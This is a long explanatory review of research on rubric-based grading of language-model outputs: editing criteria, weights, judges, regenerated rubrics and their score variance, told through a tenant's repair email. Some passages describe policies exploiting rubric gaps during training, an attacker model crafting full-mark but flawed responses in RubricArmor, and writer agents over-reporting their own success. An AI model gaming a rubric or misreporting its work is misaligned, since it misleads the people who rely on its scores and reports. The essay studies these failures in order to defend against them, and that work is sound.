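| Target distribution | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Scoring rules | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

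Attune did better in every test. With scoring rules, its lead was 8 percentage points for patients, 17 for essays and 6 for products. (The paper gives the range as 8 to 17 points, which leaves out the products.)

Attune's lead doesn't always come from responding better to edits. For the patients, Attune was 24 points ahead of the optimised prompt before either had any feedback, and the rules reduced that lead to 8. The optimised prompt improved by 42 points and Attune by 26, although Attune had less room to improve. For the essays, the rules improved Attune by 40 points and the optimised prompt by 29.

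The researchers also translated the rules into Attune's criteria by hand. The experts' rubric for patients gives a 4 only to people who are unlikely to survive, which the researchers entered as "score 4 if unresponsive". This simplification worked well, but a user who didn't know how the system represented the patients might have chosen a worse one.

Enforcing a rule exactly doesn't make it correct either. The rules for the products are very simple (an item scores 2 if it's an upholstered bed), but Attune still matched only 62% of the expert scores. The model may have filled in the table wrongly, or the experts may have used distinctions that the rules left out.

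### What people did with Attune's criteria

Eight people then used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. They included an emergency surgeon, a property lawyer and three teaching assistants, and each worked on a task close to their own field. On average, they rated their sense of control at 4.0 out of 5. The study had no comparison condition, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse with an ordinary prompt.

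Participants mostly approved of the generated criteria. Those who changed the list added one or two criteria or deleted up to three, usually because a criterion was too specific or overlapped with another. Participants checked the list near the start and rarely went back to it, spending the rest of the session on rules, examples and distributions. Other studies have found criteria drift, so more participants might have returned to the list in a longer session. They may also have used the rules, rather than the list, to express changes of mind.

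Some of their confidence had a weak basis. A few participants added a criterion, saw that GPT-4.1 marked it false for every record, and took this as a sign that the original list was complete. But GPT-4.1 could equally have misunderstood the criterion.

Participants often wanted to edit a criterion's definition, as the tenant does when she changes "is polite" to "is firm". Attune was designed for steering, but it only let them add or delete whole criteria. Several people worked around this by deleting a criterion and adding it again with a new definition. Two wanted to give examples and have the model infer the definition from them. One teaching assistant spent time trying to work out what the model was counting under "Number of Relevant Examples".

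Participants also disagreed about how criteria should combine. The surgeon wanted nested rules because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A teaching assistant preferred to add and subtract points, as a weighted rubric does, and found Attune's rules unnatural for essays.

Chopra and colleagues warn that the criteria don't reveal why the model preferred one record to another. The criteria come from the reasons GPT-4.1 gave for its choices, and those reasons may be after-the-fact rationalisations. The researchers treat the criteria as "handles for steering" rather than causal explanations, and worry that displaying them could make the scores seem more objective than they are. On this account, Attune helps users steer the scores more than it helps them understand the model. A clinician can ensure that every patient marked unresponsive gets a 4,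 but she can't be sure why the model originally gave one of them a 3.

The tenant couldn't use Attune for a single email, because it needs a collection of records to compare. It would also be expensive, since comparing a quarter of all possible pairs, as the researchers describe, would take about 31,000 comparisons for 500 essays. Attune suits an operator who scores the same kind of text repeatedly, but changing the model could undo some of the work. When the researchers ran four models on the same records, the models' scores agreed only moderately (an average weighted kappa of 0.57). Hard constraints would still apply after a switch, but many of the other scores could change.

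### Tests to run before trusting an edit

Most systems will continue to rely on a judge to interpret the criteria, so somebody has to check that the judge follows an edit. In *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade law exams, Nagl (2026) proposes testing a judge before it grades real answers. The examiner makes several controlled variants of one answer and decides in advance how each may change the score. Padding must not raise the score, a paraphrase must not change it, and removing a decisive reason must lower it. A different but legally defensible solution must keep its credit.

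These variants change the answer, not the rubric, but scoring each one under the old and new criteria can test an edit. For example, the tenant might change "asks for repair by a date" to "asks for repair by 14 November".

| Draft | Old criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for repair by 14 November | met | met |
| Makes the same request in other words | met | met |
| Asks for repair by 21 November | met | failed |
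| Asks for repair but gives no date | failed | failed |
| Mentions 14 November only as the date of a rent payment | failed | failed |

Only the verdict on the third draft should change. If the fifth draft passes, the judge is probably looking for the date without checking what it refers to. The verdicts on the other criteria should stay the same for all five drafts.

Writing down the expected verdicts can also expose a vague edit. One draft might say that the tenant will hire an engineer herself if the heater still isn't working on 14 November. She would have to decide whether an implied deadline counts, and her new criterion may not settle it. It's best to decide before seeing the judge's verdict. Nagl recommends checking judges against independent human grades, because people tend to move towards a grade they have already seen.

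The same five drafts can test a rewording. If the criterion is reworded as "gives 14 November as the deadline for the repair", every verdict should stay the same. This test is particularly important if the interface offers to improve the user's wording. Nagl cites a study in which model-written elaborations of human rubrics lowered agreement with human graders, so tidying the wording doesn't necessarily improve a criterion.

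A single changed verdict may be noise, so the judge should assess each draft several times under both versions of the criterion. Nagl similarly recommends repeated runs on a sample of exam answers under each version of the rubric. An edit that passes this test may still not work on every draft. Nagl makes the same point about tests for manipulation, which show only that known attacks fail.

When operators edit a rubric they have already used, Nagl advises them to save the corrected rubric as a new version, record what changed and regrade every earlier answer on the changed criteria. Otherwise, two customer-service emails could get different scores only because one was graded before the edit.

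The tenant won't write five test drafts to send one email, but a system could generate them when she changes the criterion. Grading each draft once under both versions would take only ten verdicts. The system could then show her that the draft asking for repair by 21 November used to pass and now fails, and prompt her to confirm whether she meant that.

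## Whether an edited criterion changes what the model does

The system can show the tenant that a draft asking for repair by 21 November used to pass and now fails, but she still needs an email that asks for the right date. Some judges don't apply edits correctly, and even when one does, her existing drafts stay the same. The system has to choose a different draft or get the policy to write a new one.

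### Five ways an edit can reach the response

The table gives rough delays for a text as short as an email.

| Route | What the system does after an edit | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric in the policy's context | Writes a new response with the edited criteria in its instructions | Seconds | One response and a longer prompt |
| Best-of-N | Scores N drafts again and keeps the best | Seconds, or longer if it needs new drafts | N drafts, and a verdict on every criterion for each |
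| Grade and revise | Tells the policy which criteria a draft failed and asks for another | Seconds to minutes | Several drafts and several rounds of grading |
| Policy trained to follow rubrics | Writes a new response from an instruction based on the rubric | Seconds | A training run in advance, then one response per edit |
| Retraining with the rubric as reward | Trains the policy on responses scored with the edited rubric | Hours or more | A new training run |

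Systems can combine these routes. For example, the policy can read the rubric and write several drafts, and the judge can then choose among them. Retraining affects every user, so an operator might retrain after collecting many edits, but not for one tenant.

### When a new weight picks the wrong draft

Suppose the tenant finds Response A too long and raises the weight of "is under 120 words" from 0.1 to 0.4. The weights now add up to 1.3, so the system divides each one by 1.3.

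| Criterion | Old weight | New weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the fault and when it began | 0.40 | 0.31 | met | met |
| Asks for repair by a date | 0.30 | 0.23 | met | failed |
| Is polite | 0.20 | 0.15 | met | met |
| Is under 120 words | 0.10 | 0.31 | failed | met |
| New score | | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Before the edit, A scored 0.9 and B scored 0.7. Now B scores higher, so best-of-2 selects B, an email with no request for a repair date. The judge's verdicts haven't changed, and the scores are calculated correctly.

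Raising one weight reduces the penalty for failing every other criterion. Leaving out the repair date used to lower a draft's score by 0.30 and now lowers it by 0.23. The winner also changes abruptly, because the two drafts differ only on brevity and the repair date, so B wins as soon as brevity has the larger weight. If the tenant had raised brevity's weight to 0.29, both scores would have changed but A would still have won, whereas at 0.31 B wins.

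She probably wanted a draft that was both under 120 words and asked for a date. That draft would score 1.0 with either set of weights, but best-of-N can select it only if the policy writes it. If one draft in ten is like this, a set of two will include at least one 19% of the time, and a set of eight 57% of the time. Scoring eight drafts also takes 32 verdicts.

The same edit would work differently on other routes. A policy that takes the rubric as input would receive the 0.4 beside the word limit, but no indication of how much shorter to make the email. In a grade-and-revise loop without weights, such as Anthropic's, the edit would do nothing, because A already failed the word limit and would have gone back for revision anyway. Revision would suit the tenant better, since the policy could shorten A and keep the date. An interface for best-of-N could also let her mark the date as required,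 so that the system rejects any draft without a date, whatever its score.

### Asking the user first, then writing the rubric

Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, combine two of these routes. Their system has a stakeholder (the person who wants the work done), a manager model that writes the rubric, and worker models that do the task. It works as follows:

1. The manager reads the task and asks the stakeholder clarifying questions.
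2. It turns the answers into a rubric with weights that sum to 1. Each criterion comes with a check, either a piece of code or a model acting as judge.
3. The workers receive the rubric as part of their instructions.
4. If there are several outputs, the system scores each one with the rubric and keeps the best.

The manager in the experiments was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In supervised training, it learned to imitate example conversations and rubrics. In reinforcement learning, it proposed four rubrics for each task, and a worker followed each one. The manager's reward was the output's score on a rubric written by experts, minus penalties for asking questions and for checks that were slow or expensive. The researchers report that asking one question reduced the manager's reward by about 18% and asking ten reduced it by 60%. This training favours managers that ask few questions, so the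 tenant's phone call with her landlord might never come up.

Masters and colleagues used 219 tasks from GDPVal, a benchmark of professional work such as preparing spreadsheets and reports, and kept 44 for testing. The table shows the mean return, where an output's return is its score on the expert rubric, from 0 to 1.

| Rubric given to the worker | One output | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
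| From the manager after supervised training | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| From the manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The expert rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

When the worker produces only one output, a rubric can help only by being in the worker's context. In that setting, the best learned rubric raised the return by 0.04, which may be noise given the standard deviation of 0.12. The expert rubric raised it by 0.12. But a worker given the exact scoring criteria still reached only 0.70, so putting a criterion in the instructions doesn't guarantee that the output will meet it.

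Most of the gain from the learned rubrics appeared with eight outputs. The difference between the two kinds of training was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.018), although the manager trained with reinforcement learning won on 22 tasks and lost on 19. An appendix describes the main measure as the highest true return among a task's outputs. If the best-of-eight figures for the learned rubrics use that measure, they show the quality of the best output, which may not be the one the rubric chose. The first row can't use it in the same way, since the best of eight outputs should normally beat a single one.

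The researchers therefore also tested whether the learned rubrics ranked outputs in the same order as the expert rubrics. They used NDCG@8, which gives most credit for putting the best of eight outputs near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. The score was 0.80 for rubrics that the manager wrote without asking any questions, 0.81 after supervised training and 0.87 after reinforcement learning. These numbers look high partly because even a random order scores well above zero. For eight outputs with true scores evenly spaced from 0.3 to 1.0, it would average about 0.88. It's hard to judge how good 0.87 is without knowing what a random order would score on the real outputs. Agreement improved most for writing and legal tasks and fell for operational ones.

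ARCANE's stakeholder was simulated by a model that answered the manager's questions consistently with a finished expert rubric, so its preferences were fixed from the start. People often don't know what they want at the start, and Shankar and colleagues found that their participants changed their criteria while grading. The evidence that the rubrics are legible is also indirect. Masters and colleagues counted criteria (about 12 per rubric) and tokens (17 or 18 per criterion) and compared examples with the expert versions, but they did not have anyone read a rubric and explain it.

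Masters and colleagues say that people can inspect, edit or override the criteria and weights when they use the system, and the abstract mentions trading correctness against conciseness without retraining. None of the main experiments tests this. The closest runs, in the appendices, vary the penalties for questions and for expensive checks, but those penalties are part of the manager's training reward, so changing them requires retraining the manager. The results show that replacing a whole rubric with a better one improves the work, but they don't show what happens when a stakeholder changes one line.

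### Telling the policy what it failed

A model may do better if it learns which criteria its draft failed. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 problems in fields including law, maths and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. A model answered and could then revise its answer up to four times. The table shows how many of its final answers passed.

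| What the model saw before revising | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The whole checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| The items it had failed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Before revising, the two models had passed 29.5% and 4.7%, so revising alone made almost no difference. Reading the criteria helped both models a great deal, and being told which ones they had failed helped even more. Smaller models benefited less, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1% when told which criteria it had failed.

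These gains may be larger than a user would get from editing an ordinary rubric. Lee and colleagues' checklists mostly came from reference answers, and about a third of the problems were in maths, so some items may have given away part of the solution. An ordinary criterion for an email, such as "Is under 120 words", specifies what the policy should fix but supplies none of the text.

When Lee and colleagues gave models only half of the checklist, the models fixed the items they were told about but still struggled with the rest. A model will therefore probably act on a criterion that a user adds, but the loop is unlikely to make up for one that nobody wrote down. Grading with GPT-4.1 cost about three cents and took about 23 seconds per problem, not counting the cost of writing the answers.

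Outcomes, the Anthropic feature in which a separate grader checks an agent's work against a developer's rubric, is a loop of this kind. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that it raised agents' success rate by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. It also reports improvements of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These figures come from Anthropic's internal tests, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks. The tests compared agents with and without Outcomes, so they don't measure the effect of editing one criterion.

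Spiral, one of the customers in the announcement, is closer to the tenant's case. It is a writing tool from the company Every that scores drafts against Every's editorial principles and the user's own voice, and returns only those that pass. The announcement doesn't mention whether Spiral's users can see or change that rubric.

The wording of a criterion can determine how many revisions the agent makes. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had an agent write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The task listed seven topics, including the finances of a named charging company. The rubric more specifically required the brief to state the company's net income or loss and cite an annual or quarterly report filed with the US financial regulator, rather than a press release.

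The first draft cited a news article and lacked a figure for another topic. The second draft supplied the figure and cited a document on the regulator's website, but the document was a press release the company had filed there, so the grader rejected it. The third draft cited the annual report and passed. If the developer had loosened the criterion to "cites a document on the regulator's website", the second draft would presumably have passed. Nowicki and Bhat draw the same conclusion, although they didn't run the looser version.

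In this design, the agent writing the brief sees the task description and the grader's feedback, but not the rubric. An edit to the rubric therefore can't affect the first draft. If the tenant changed her limit to 80 words, her first email might still be too long, and she would have to wait for a second draft. A developer can avoid this by also putting the rubric in the writer's instructions. Nowicki and Bhat agree that this helps the writer but say it can't replace the grader, because a writer that checks its own work will report success whenever it believes it has succeeded.

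They also warn that graders tend to approve everything unless the rubric requires evidence. A grader can confirm that a brief "covers" a topic by finding a paragraph about it, but if the criterion requires a cost in dollars per kilowatt, the grader has to check for that figure.

### Training a policy to follow rubrics

A developer can also train the policy in advance to respond to instructions based on rubrics. Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, did this with four rubrics for writing style and three target levels for each: low, moderate and extremely high. One rubric rewards ornate prose, so an extremely high score means very ornate writing and a low score means plain writing. The method has four steps:

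1. A large model receives a writing task, a rubric and a target level, and writes a response to match.
2. It condenses the rubric and the target level into an instruction of two or three sentences.
3. Two responses to the same task at different levels become two training examples. The ornate response is the preferred one under the ornate instruction, and the plain response is the preferred one under the plain instruction.
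4. A smaller model trains on these examples with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

The smaller model can't succeed by always writing in one style, because the preference reverses with the instruction. Gallego trained five open models on 900 examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored their writing from 0 to 100 using the full rubrics. A response counted as accurate if its score fell in the intended band (40 or less for "low", more than 92.5 for "extremely high").

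| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rocinante-12B | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The untrained models received the same instructions, so the middle column shows the effect of the instructions alone. Training helped every model. With best-of-N, the trained Mistral-Nemo scored higher than the untrained one for every number of drafts.

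The tests used the same rubrics and levels as the training, so they show that the models learned to switch between a dozen known settings. A user who writes a new criterion would be asking for something the models weren't trained on. She might also edit a criterion that isn't included in the policy's instruction. The ornate rubric has five weighted criteria, including one for challenging conventional taste and one for joking about its own excess. These two are worth 25% of the score together, but the published instruction for an extremely high score mentions neither. Deleting either one could leave the policy's instruction unchanged.

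Larger models may not need this training. Gallego gave DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini the full rubric and a target level in the prompt. With a low target, they averaged 14.1 and 23.1, respectively, and with an extremely high target, 96.3 and 97.9. Without a rubric, they scored 80.1 and 71.0. Both models could therefore raise or lower their scores on request, at least for differences in style as obvious as these. A subtler request, such as "slightly firmer, but still polite", would be a harder test.

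### Retraining after an edit

A developer needs to train the model twice, changing only the rubric's wording, to find out what an edit does through training. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for one edit in *RubricOpt*. During DPO training, they put the rubric in the prompt beside pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of using it as a reward, and they removed it before testing the model.

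After one round of training, Chen and colleagues had the policy, Qwen3-4B, review its failures and suggest changes to the rubric. The system accepted one. Under the old wording, the model had to avoid unsupported claims, but it was unclear whether common knowledge needed a source. The new wording, seven words longer, allowed common knowledge only if it was "explicitly sourced". They then continued training with each wording from the same starting point, using the same data and random seed.

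| Benchmark | Before further training | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 14.96 | 18.05 | 17.80 |
| MATH-Hard | 64.18 | 63.82 | 63.72 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| WildBench (real user requests) | 3.73 | 3.78 | 3.84 |

The edit raised the MT-Bench score by about 0.41 and made little difference elsewhere. Further training with the old wording raised BBH by 3.09 points and lowered MT-Bench by 0.51, so the extra training had larger effects than the edit. An operator who edited a rubric, retrained the model and compared it with the previous version could easily credit the edit with an improvement that came from the extra training. Chen and colleagues recommend testing each edit against a version trained for as long with the old rubric.

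The experiment shows that seven words can change a model's scores, but none of these benchmarks measures whether the model became more careful about sourcing common knowledge, which was the point of the edit. The experiment also had only one run for each wording, and some of the feedback behind the edit came from the same questions that Chen and colleagues used for testing.

Large edits during training may also destabilise the policy. For this reason, *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics while the policy learns, prompts its updating model to make minor changes or none when training is going well. This is advice in a prompt and not an experimental result, but an operator who wants to rewrite half a rubric would be wise to try it on a small run first.

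### What a deleted or loosened criterion lets through

When a user deletes a criterion, the judge stops checking it, and drafts that ignore it no longer lose points. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of errors a rubric can miss. In one, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital's name. In the other, a response with a wrong definition of convergence passes because the rubric requires a definition but doesn't specify what it should contain.

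A model wrote both rubrics, but users could easily create the same gaps by editing. Someone might delete a criterion about where Paris is because it seems too obvious to check, or shorten a fussy criterion to "defines convergence" to make it easier to read.

A gap in the rubric does more harm when the system searches harder for a high score. A policy that only reads the rubric still has the tenant's request, so it may ask for a repair date even if the rubric doesn't require one. Best-of-N can select a response that exploits the gap only if one of the drafts does so, which becomes more likely as N grows. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces thousands of responses and learns from those that score well, so a flaw the rubric doesn't penalize can become common. Adding criteria during training can catch some of these flaws, but only after the policy has started producing them.

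Yang and colleagues' system, RubricArmor, looks for the gaps before training. It repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but do the task badly, and describes the flaw.
2. A judge checks that the response really gets full marks.
3. Another model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria have survived.

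The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. Across nine sets of response pairs, average accuracy in identifying the better response was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the original rubrics and 74.0% with the best competing method. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so a user would have about as much to read as before.

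Having the attacker write actual bad responses helped. When it only described possible flaws, accuracy averaged 71.7% and fell below that of the original rubrics on two of the nine test sets. Apparently, criticising a rubric without an example response can lead to repairs that penalise good answers.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user queries, using the rubrics as rewards. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures. On the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics and to 18.2% with the original ones. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, which rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with the repaired rubrics and to 41.7% with the originals. Rewriting criteria can therefore change what a model does after training, but the size of the effect varies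 a lot. Yang and colleagues describe the results as indirect evidence that their models exploited the rubrics less.

A system could also screen the edits. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a reviewing model to reject revisions that weaken an unmet requirement or reward generic language in place of required content. This makes sense for revisions that a model proposes during training, but the same rule could stop the tenant from deleting the repair date after she had agreed on one by phone. When a person makes the edit, it would be better to warn them than to block the change.

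The warning could use RubricArmor's attack. When the tenant deletes "asks for repair by a date", the system could write the worst email that still gets full marks under the remaining criteria, perhaps a polite 60-word email that says the heater broke on Monday but doesn't ask for anything. She can ignore the warning if she has already arranged the repair, but if she was only tidying the list, she would probably put the criterion back.

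## How much a rubric changes when it is generated again

Suppose the tenant changes one criterion, the system generates a new rubric that includes her change, and her email's score rises from 0.82 to 0.87. She can't tell from the score whether her edit caused the rise. The judge may have ruled differently on a criterion she didn't touch, or the generator may have replaced some of the other criteria. If the operator has switched to another generator model since yesterday, that could also have changed the criteria.

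### Three rubrics for the same task

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) measures how much scores vary when the judge repeats its scoring and when the generator writes a new rubric. The rubrics are for scoring patches, or proposed code changes, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. For each task, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the project's code as it stood before the fix and writes about ten yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 judges each patch against the criteria, and the score is the usual weighted sum.

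The researchers independently generated three rubrics for each of 100 of these tasks, using the same model and instructions each time. The three sets of rubrics had almost the same average length (10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria). Each criterion belongs to one of four categories, such as whether the patch does what the problem report asks, and each category's average share of the weight differed by at most 0.005 between sets. The generator would seem extremely consistent if judged only by these averages.

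The scores were much less consistent. GPT-5.4 judged each of four patches per task five times under each rubric, which separates the judge's variation from the generator's.

| | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
| Agreement on the order of the four patches (Kendall's τ) | 0.960 | 0.732–0.750 |
| Tasks with exactly the same order | 63 of 100 | 33–37 of 100 |

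Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as they did when the same rubric was used again. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, about one pair of patches in fifty switched order when judged again with the same rubric, compared with about one in eight with a new rubric. The last row understates the difference, because a task counted towards the 63 only if all five runs agreed, whereas the other figures compare two rubrics at a time.

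These patches were also fairly easy to rank, because they were the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring submissions for each task, plus the project's own fix. Across all 1,451 submissions to the 100 tasks, τ between rubrics was only 0.67 to 0.68, and a patch's score differed by an average of 0.11 from one rubric to another.

The figures also give a rough division of the variation by source. Each score in the comparison between rubrics was an average of five judgments, so it still contains a fifth of the judge's variance:

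variance from the rubric ≈ 0.0814² − 0.0200²/5 ≈ 0.0065

variance from the judge ≈ 0.0200² = 0.0004

By this estimate, if the system writes a new rubric and judges a patch once, about 94% of the variance comes from the rubric. The estimate applies the average standard deviations to every patch, so 94% is only a rough figure.

Gerek and colleagues describe a rubric as a sample. They imagine a full list of everything the task requires that a judge could check from the text, with a weight for each requirement. Nobody writes this list, but the generator picks about ten items from it, sometimes adding a few that don't belong. If it picked n equally weighted requirements at random, and a patch met a share p of the full list, the standard deviation of the score would be

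√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 10, that is about 0.13. The measured figure is lower, probably because every new rubric repeats the most obvious requirements. But with only ten criteria, replacing two or three can still change the score noticeably.

Regeneration matters less to an operator who averages over many tasks. Over the 77 tasks that had both patches that passed the project's tests and patches that failed them, a passing patch outscored a failing one on average 84.2%, 84.2% and 81.8% of the time under the three sets of rubrics. The results for individual tasks correlated at only 0.58 to 0.74 between sets. An operator comparing two models might therefore reach the same conclusion with any of the three sets, but the tenant has only one email and one rubric, so no averaging reduces the variation.

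### Variation from the judge

With the rubric fixed, GPT-5.4 was quite consistent. Its five verdicts differed for 4.8% of patch-criterion pairs, and 275 of the 400 patches got the same score every time. Scores near the middle of the scale varied most.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method that Gerek and colleagues adapted, reports a smaller test of the judge. GPT-5 judged 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, judging each criterion five times on the same patch. A criterion was "flaky" if any of the five verdicts differed, which happened for 2% of Sonnet's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. The criteria stayed the same throughout, so the test didn't measure how many of them either model would write again. Similarly, in *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini's verdicts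 on expert-written criteria agreed 97.2% of the time across eight runs.

These low averages can hide large errors. In one of Gerek and colleagues' tasks, the problem report called for a new default permission for uploaded files. Four patches made the same effective change and no others, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Several criteria depended on the same line of code, so misreading that line could remove most of a patch's points.

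Changing the judge's settings can also shift the scores. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium changed the average score over five runs by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. It also made the judge slightly less consistent and increased its output about tenfold. An operator who changes the judge's settings between two scorings could therefore shift the scores as much as a new rubric would.

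### An edit worth 0.05

In a ten-criterion rubric with weights averaging 2, a criterion with weight 1 is worth 0.05. Suppose the tenant's edit should raise her email's score by that much, and that rubrics for emails vary as much as rubrics for code.

If the system writes a whole new rubric around her edit, the old and new scores vary independently, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of one score, or about 0.12. Assuming a normal distribution, the score would rise about two thirds of the time and fall about one third of the time, even though her edit worked perfectly. With no edit at all, it would rise half the time, so she couldn't learn much from one before-and-after comparison.

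If the system instead leaves the rest of the rubric unchanged, the only remaining variation is in the judge's verdicts. The standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.03, and the score would rise about 96% of the time. The system can reduce the variation further by keeping the old verdicts on the criteria she didn't edit and judging only the one she changed.

Rubrics for emails could change less or more than assumed. A repair request is simpler than a software fix, so a generator might keep choosing the same criteria. But when a rubric has only four criteria, replacing one changes more of it. Gerek and colleagues also used only one generator model, and three rubrics per task give only a rough estimate of how much the rubrics vary.

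### Why similar criteria can give different scores

Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *RubricRM* that regenerated rubrics are largely stable. Their model compares two images made from the same instruction by writing a rubric, usually with three or four criteria, and then scoring each image from 0 to 4 on every criterion. They generated five rubrics for each instruction, matched criteria with similar meanings, and calculated how similar the matched criteria were, which is not a measure of how stable the rubrics are.

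| Rubrics compared | Making images | Editing images |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Different instructions of the same type | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Instructions of different types | 0.563 | 0.612 |

Rubrics for the same instruction are the most alike, as one would hope. But even rubrics for different types of instruction score about 0.6, probably because many of them ask about things like image quality. Relative to that baseline, a second rubric for the same instruction gets slightly less than halfway to a perfect match of 1.

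The weights of matched criteria differed by an average of 0.102 for making images and 0.110 for editing them. Kan and colleagues call these differences small, but when a rubric has three or four criteria, the average weight is only about 0.25 to 0.33, so a typical difference is around a third of a criterion's weight.

The researchers didn't compare the scores, so neither measure shows whether the new rubric would lead to the same choice of image. The heater email shows how similar criteria could lead to a different choice. Suppose the generator writes a new rubric for the tenant. Response B happens to mention when she is at home, and Response A doesn't.

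| Criterion in the new rubric | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what is wrong and since when | 0.4 | met | met |
| Offers times for a visit | 0.3 | failed | met |
| Is courteous | 0.2 | met | met |
| Is no longer than 120 words | 0.1 | failed | met |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Three of the four criteria mean almost the same as before and the weights are identical, but the new rubric reverses the order of the two responses. The old one gave Response A 0.9 and Response B 0.7. If the generator had instead replaced "is polite" with "greets the landlord by name" and both drafts did so, the rubric would look less similar but the scores wouldn't change.

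To measure how stable scores are, researchers need to score the same responses with each rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026) gives some evidence that measuring how similar the rubrics are is a poor substitute. It compared scores from generated rubrics with scores from human-written ones and found correlations between 0.331 and 0.545. Simple prompt changes that made the generated rubrics more like the human ones didn't always make the scores agree better. Giving the generator rubrics from similar requests improved both similarity and agreement.

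Researchers who know that two rubrics may use different parts of the scale often compare rankings instead of scores. *GenRubric* (2026) does this when comparing generated rubrics with expert ones, and Gerek and colleagues recommend it for regenerated rubrics. Comparing rankings is fairer, but rankings can change too, as the heater example shows.

### When a different model writes the rubric

Operators sometimes replace the generator model, for example when a cheaper or better one comes out. Raghavendra and colleagues had seven models write rubrics for the same benchmark and used them to score the projects' own fixes, which all pass the tests. The fixes scored 0.87 on average with rubrics from Claude Opus 4.5, 0.84 with GPT-5's, 0.81 with Gemini 3 Pro's and 0.67 with Qwen3-32B's.

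Random variation between rubrics would mostly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, so these gaps probably reflect lasting differences between the models. A rule such as "accept anything above 0.85" would then be stricter with one model than with another. Qwen3-32B's figure is harder to interpret because the model produced a valid rubric for only about three quarters of the tasks, so its average may cover a different set of tasks from the other models' averages.

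Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote longer rubrics, averaging more than 20 criteria per task, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B. When Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics to choose the best of 16 patches, they got a working patch for about 54% of tasks with rubrics from the leading models and about 43% with those from Qwen3-32B. Changing the generator can therefore improve the rubrics, which is a good reason not to freeze them forever.

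Kan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna write rubrics for the same 400 pairs of images, then compared the criteria. The overlap between two models' rubrics averaged 0.534 and ranged from 0.453 for Gemini and GPT to 0.608 for Claude and GPT. The researchers consider this substantial agreement, since people can prefer an image for several valid reasons. However, the models knew which image people had preferred, so their rubrics explain a known choice and might overlap less without that information. The overlap is also on a different scale from the similarity figures for repeated rubrics, so the two experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from changing the model.

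A user who switches generator models could see both effects at once, because the new model also writes a fresh rubric. To separate them, researchers would need several models to each write several rubrics for the same tasks, and a fixed judge to score the same responses with each rubric.

### Freezing, versioning and averaging

The simplest remedy is to save the rubric and keep using it. Kan and colleagues do this during reinforcement learning. They explain that rewards wouldn't be comparable if each attempt at judging a pair of images had its own criteria and weights. After training, they let the model write new rubrics again.

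Freezing a rubric also saves money. Gerek and colleagues spent about $0.25 at the median to write a rubric, and about half a cent to judge a patch with it. Writing the rubric is expensive because an agent has to explore the code first. A rubric for an email would cost far less, but reusing it would still save money.

However, a frozen rubric keeps its faults. If the first draft left out the tenant's phone number, every later draft could leave it out without losing points. The user may also want different things after reading a few drafts, so she needs a way to unfreeze the rubric.

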